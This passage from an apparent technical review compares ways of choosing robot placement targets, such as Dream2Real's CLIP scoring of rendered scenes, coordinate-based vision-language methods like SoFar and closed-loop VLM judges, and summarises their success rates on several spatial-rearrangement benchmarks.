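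The successes therefore hardly conflict with the failures on relation benchmarks. Those benchmarks require a model to tell an arrangement from its reversal, while most of Dream2Real's tasks require it to tell fruit in a bowl from fruit elsewhere, or a complete pattern from a broken one. When the reversed arrangement is also a candidate, as with the fork and the knife, the model fails as it does on the benchmarks.

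### Choosing once and training a policy

How a robot uses a score matters as much as which states are candidates. In the earlier example with 100 steps, the policy with the highest return built the swapped stack, although the intended one scored slightly higher. Given renders of both stacks, a system like Dream2Real would choose the intended one, because it compares only finished states and ignores the time needed to build them.

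The renders also remove much of the nuisance variation that a policy could learn to exploit. Every candidate has the same camera position and lighting, and the arm does not appear. A system that chooses from a fixed grid also cannot produce a state outside that grid, however high that state would score.

Choosing is the harder test in one respect, however, because a single wrong pose with an unusually high score can beat the right one. Suppose the scores of the wrong poses vary independently and normally with standard deviation σ. The highest of ten would be about 1.5σ above their average, and the highest of a thousand about 3.2σ above it. With a finer grid, the right pose therefore needs a larger lead over the average wrong pose, unless neighbouring poses have similar scores. Smoothing should help by lowering isolated peaks, although removing it changed the outcome of only one attempt in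 each of the first two scenes.

In an experiment on object rotation, a model chose more accurately from a shorter list. Ding, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted Dream2Real in *Open6DOR* by replacing CLIP with GPT-4V, a model that takes images and answers in words. GPT-4V chose a correct rotation in 31.1% of tasks. They then sampled 3,600 rotations, dropped the object from each one in a physics simulator, and grouped the resulting stable poses into a few kinds. GPT-4V chose correctly among these in 38.0% of tasks, and a second round of choices around its first pick raised this to 43.7%.

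A designer could combine the two approaches by using CLIP scores to choose a target pose from renders, then rewarding a policy for reducing the object's measured distance to that pose. The scores would affect training only through the choice of target. A wrong target would still teach the robot the wrong goal, but the robot could not learn to exploit other errors in the scores.

### Left, right, front and behind in later tests

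Other groups have tested adapted versions of Dream2Real on tasks with more directions, and most results were poor. Ding and colleagues' benchmark has 1,028 simulated positioning tasks, such as placing an apple to the right of a spoon. They skipped the scan and supplied exact 3D models because the original system took more than ten minutes per task. The adapted version succeeded in 19.9% of tasks with basic directions (left, right, on top, behind and in front) and 23.5% overall. Their own system, Open6DOR-GPT, which gives GPT-4V the measured centres and sizes of the objects, reached 78.0%.

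Nearly half of the basic tasks involve left or right, and the benchmark checks on which side of the reference object the chosen position lies. A system that guessed the side at random should succeed in about 23% of the basic tasks even if it failed all the others. The adapted version did worse than that, so CLIP's weakness with left and right cannot be the only cause. Ding and colleagues also do not say whether CLIP or GPT-4V scored the position tasks, so we cannot tell whether the result reflects CLIP's scoring.

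They abandoned the design because it is slow and because the scoring model's limited grasp of three dimensions makes it "an incompetent critic". *SoFar* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with *Open6DOR*, reports a similar comparison on an extended version of the benchmark. Dream2Real reached 15.9% on position and took 358 seconds per task, against 93.0% and 8.5 seconds for SoFar. SoFar writes each object's position, size and orientation into a text description, and a vision-language model uses this and the image to calculate where the object being moved should go. This is close to the coordinate rules of the previous section, except that the model works out the target for each instruction instead of applying a fixed rule.

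People rated Dream2Real more favorably in a small study. In *Learn from the Past*, Cao, Mckenna and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a robot's arrangements matched the instructions. In one group of tasks, the robot had to put an eggplant to the left of, to the right of, in front of, behind or far away from a plate.

| Method | Eggplant and plate | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
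| Random placement | 1.63 | 3.94 |
| Adapted Dream2Real | 6.16 | 6.81 |
| Language model with coordinates | 5.51 | 7.93 |
| Language model with coordinates and a past example | 8.67 | 9.14 |

On the eggplant tasks, the language model beat image scoring only when it had both the coordinates and the positions of objects in a similar arrangement made by a person. But each figure in the middle column is based on only five arrangements, so one more correct placement could change the order of the two middle rows. Cao and colleagues' system uses CLIP only to name the objects that a segmentation model has outlined.

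### Newer judges of imagined scenes

Some recent systems have returned to judging renders, but with models that generate text. *Text-Guided 6D Object Pose Rearrangement via Closed-Loop VLM Agents* (Baik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the grid of candidates with a loop. A vision-language model checks renders from several sides against the instruction. If the scene does not fit, the model proposes a movement, the software applies it to the 3D scene, and the model checks again. With GPT-5.2, this method succeeded in 94.4% of position tasks on the extended Open6DOR benchmark, compared with 93.7% for SoFar with the same model. Judging renders can therefore match reasoning from coordinates on position tasks, given a much more capable judge than CLIP.

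Even this judge needs help with direction because left in a front view becomes right in a back view, so Baik and colleagues draw coordinate axes on the target object. On a sample of 180 position tasks, success fell from 85.6% to 71.7% when they described the axes only in text. A good target pose also does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task. In a simulated test of stacking a green block on a yellow one, the robot grasped the green block in 50.0% of attempts and completed the stack in 37.5%. Repeated calls to a large model also make the loop too slow for control that needs quick responses.

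*SceneDesigner3D* (2026) describes a search for furniture layouts that falls between choosing from a fixed list and training a policy. Claude Opus 5.5 judges each new layout by comparing its renders with those of the previous layout, and its comments guide the next round of changes. Because the candidates depend on earlier judgments, the search has more chances to find layouts that the judge overrates than it would with a fixed list. But the judge also receives a labelled floor plan and a list of object positions, so it does not have to infer the arrangement from the renders alone.

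A model may recognise a good placement more easily than it can propose one, which is the reason for scoring finished scenes. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind on RoboSpatial, a benchmark of spatial questions. OpenAI's Astra model scored 92.0% on judging whether a placement is compatible with the scene and 78.0% on questions about how objects are arranged, but 0.0% when it had to mark points in free space.
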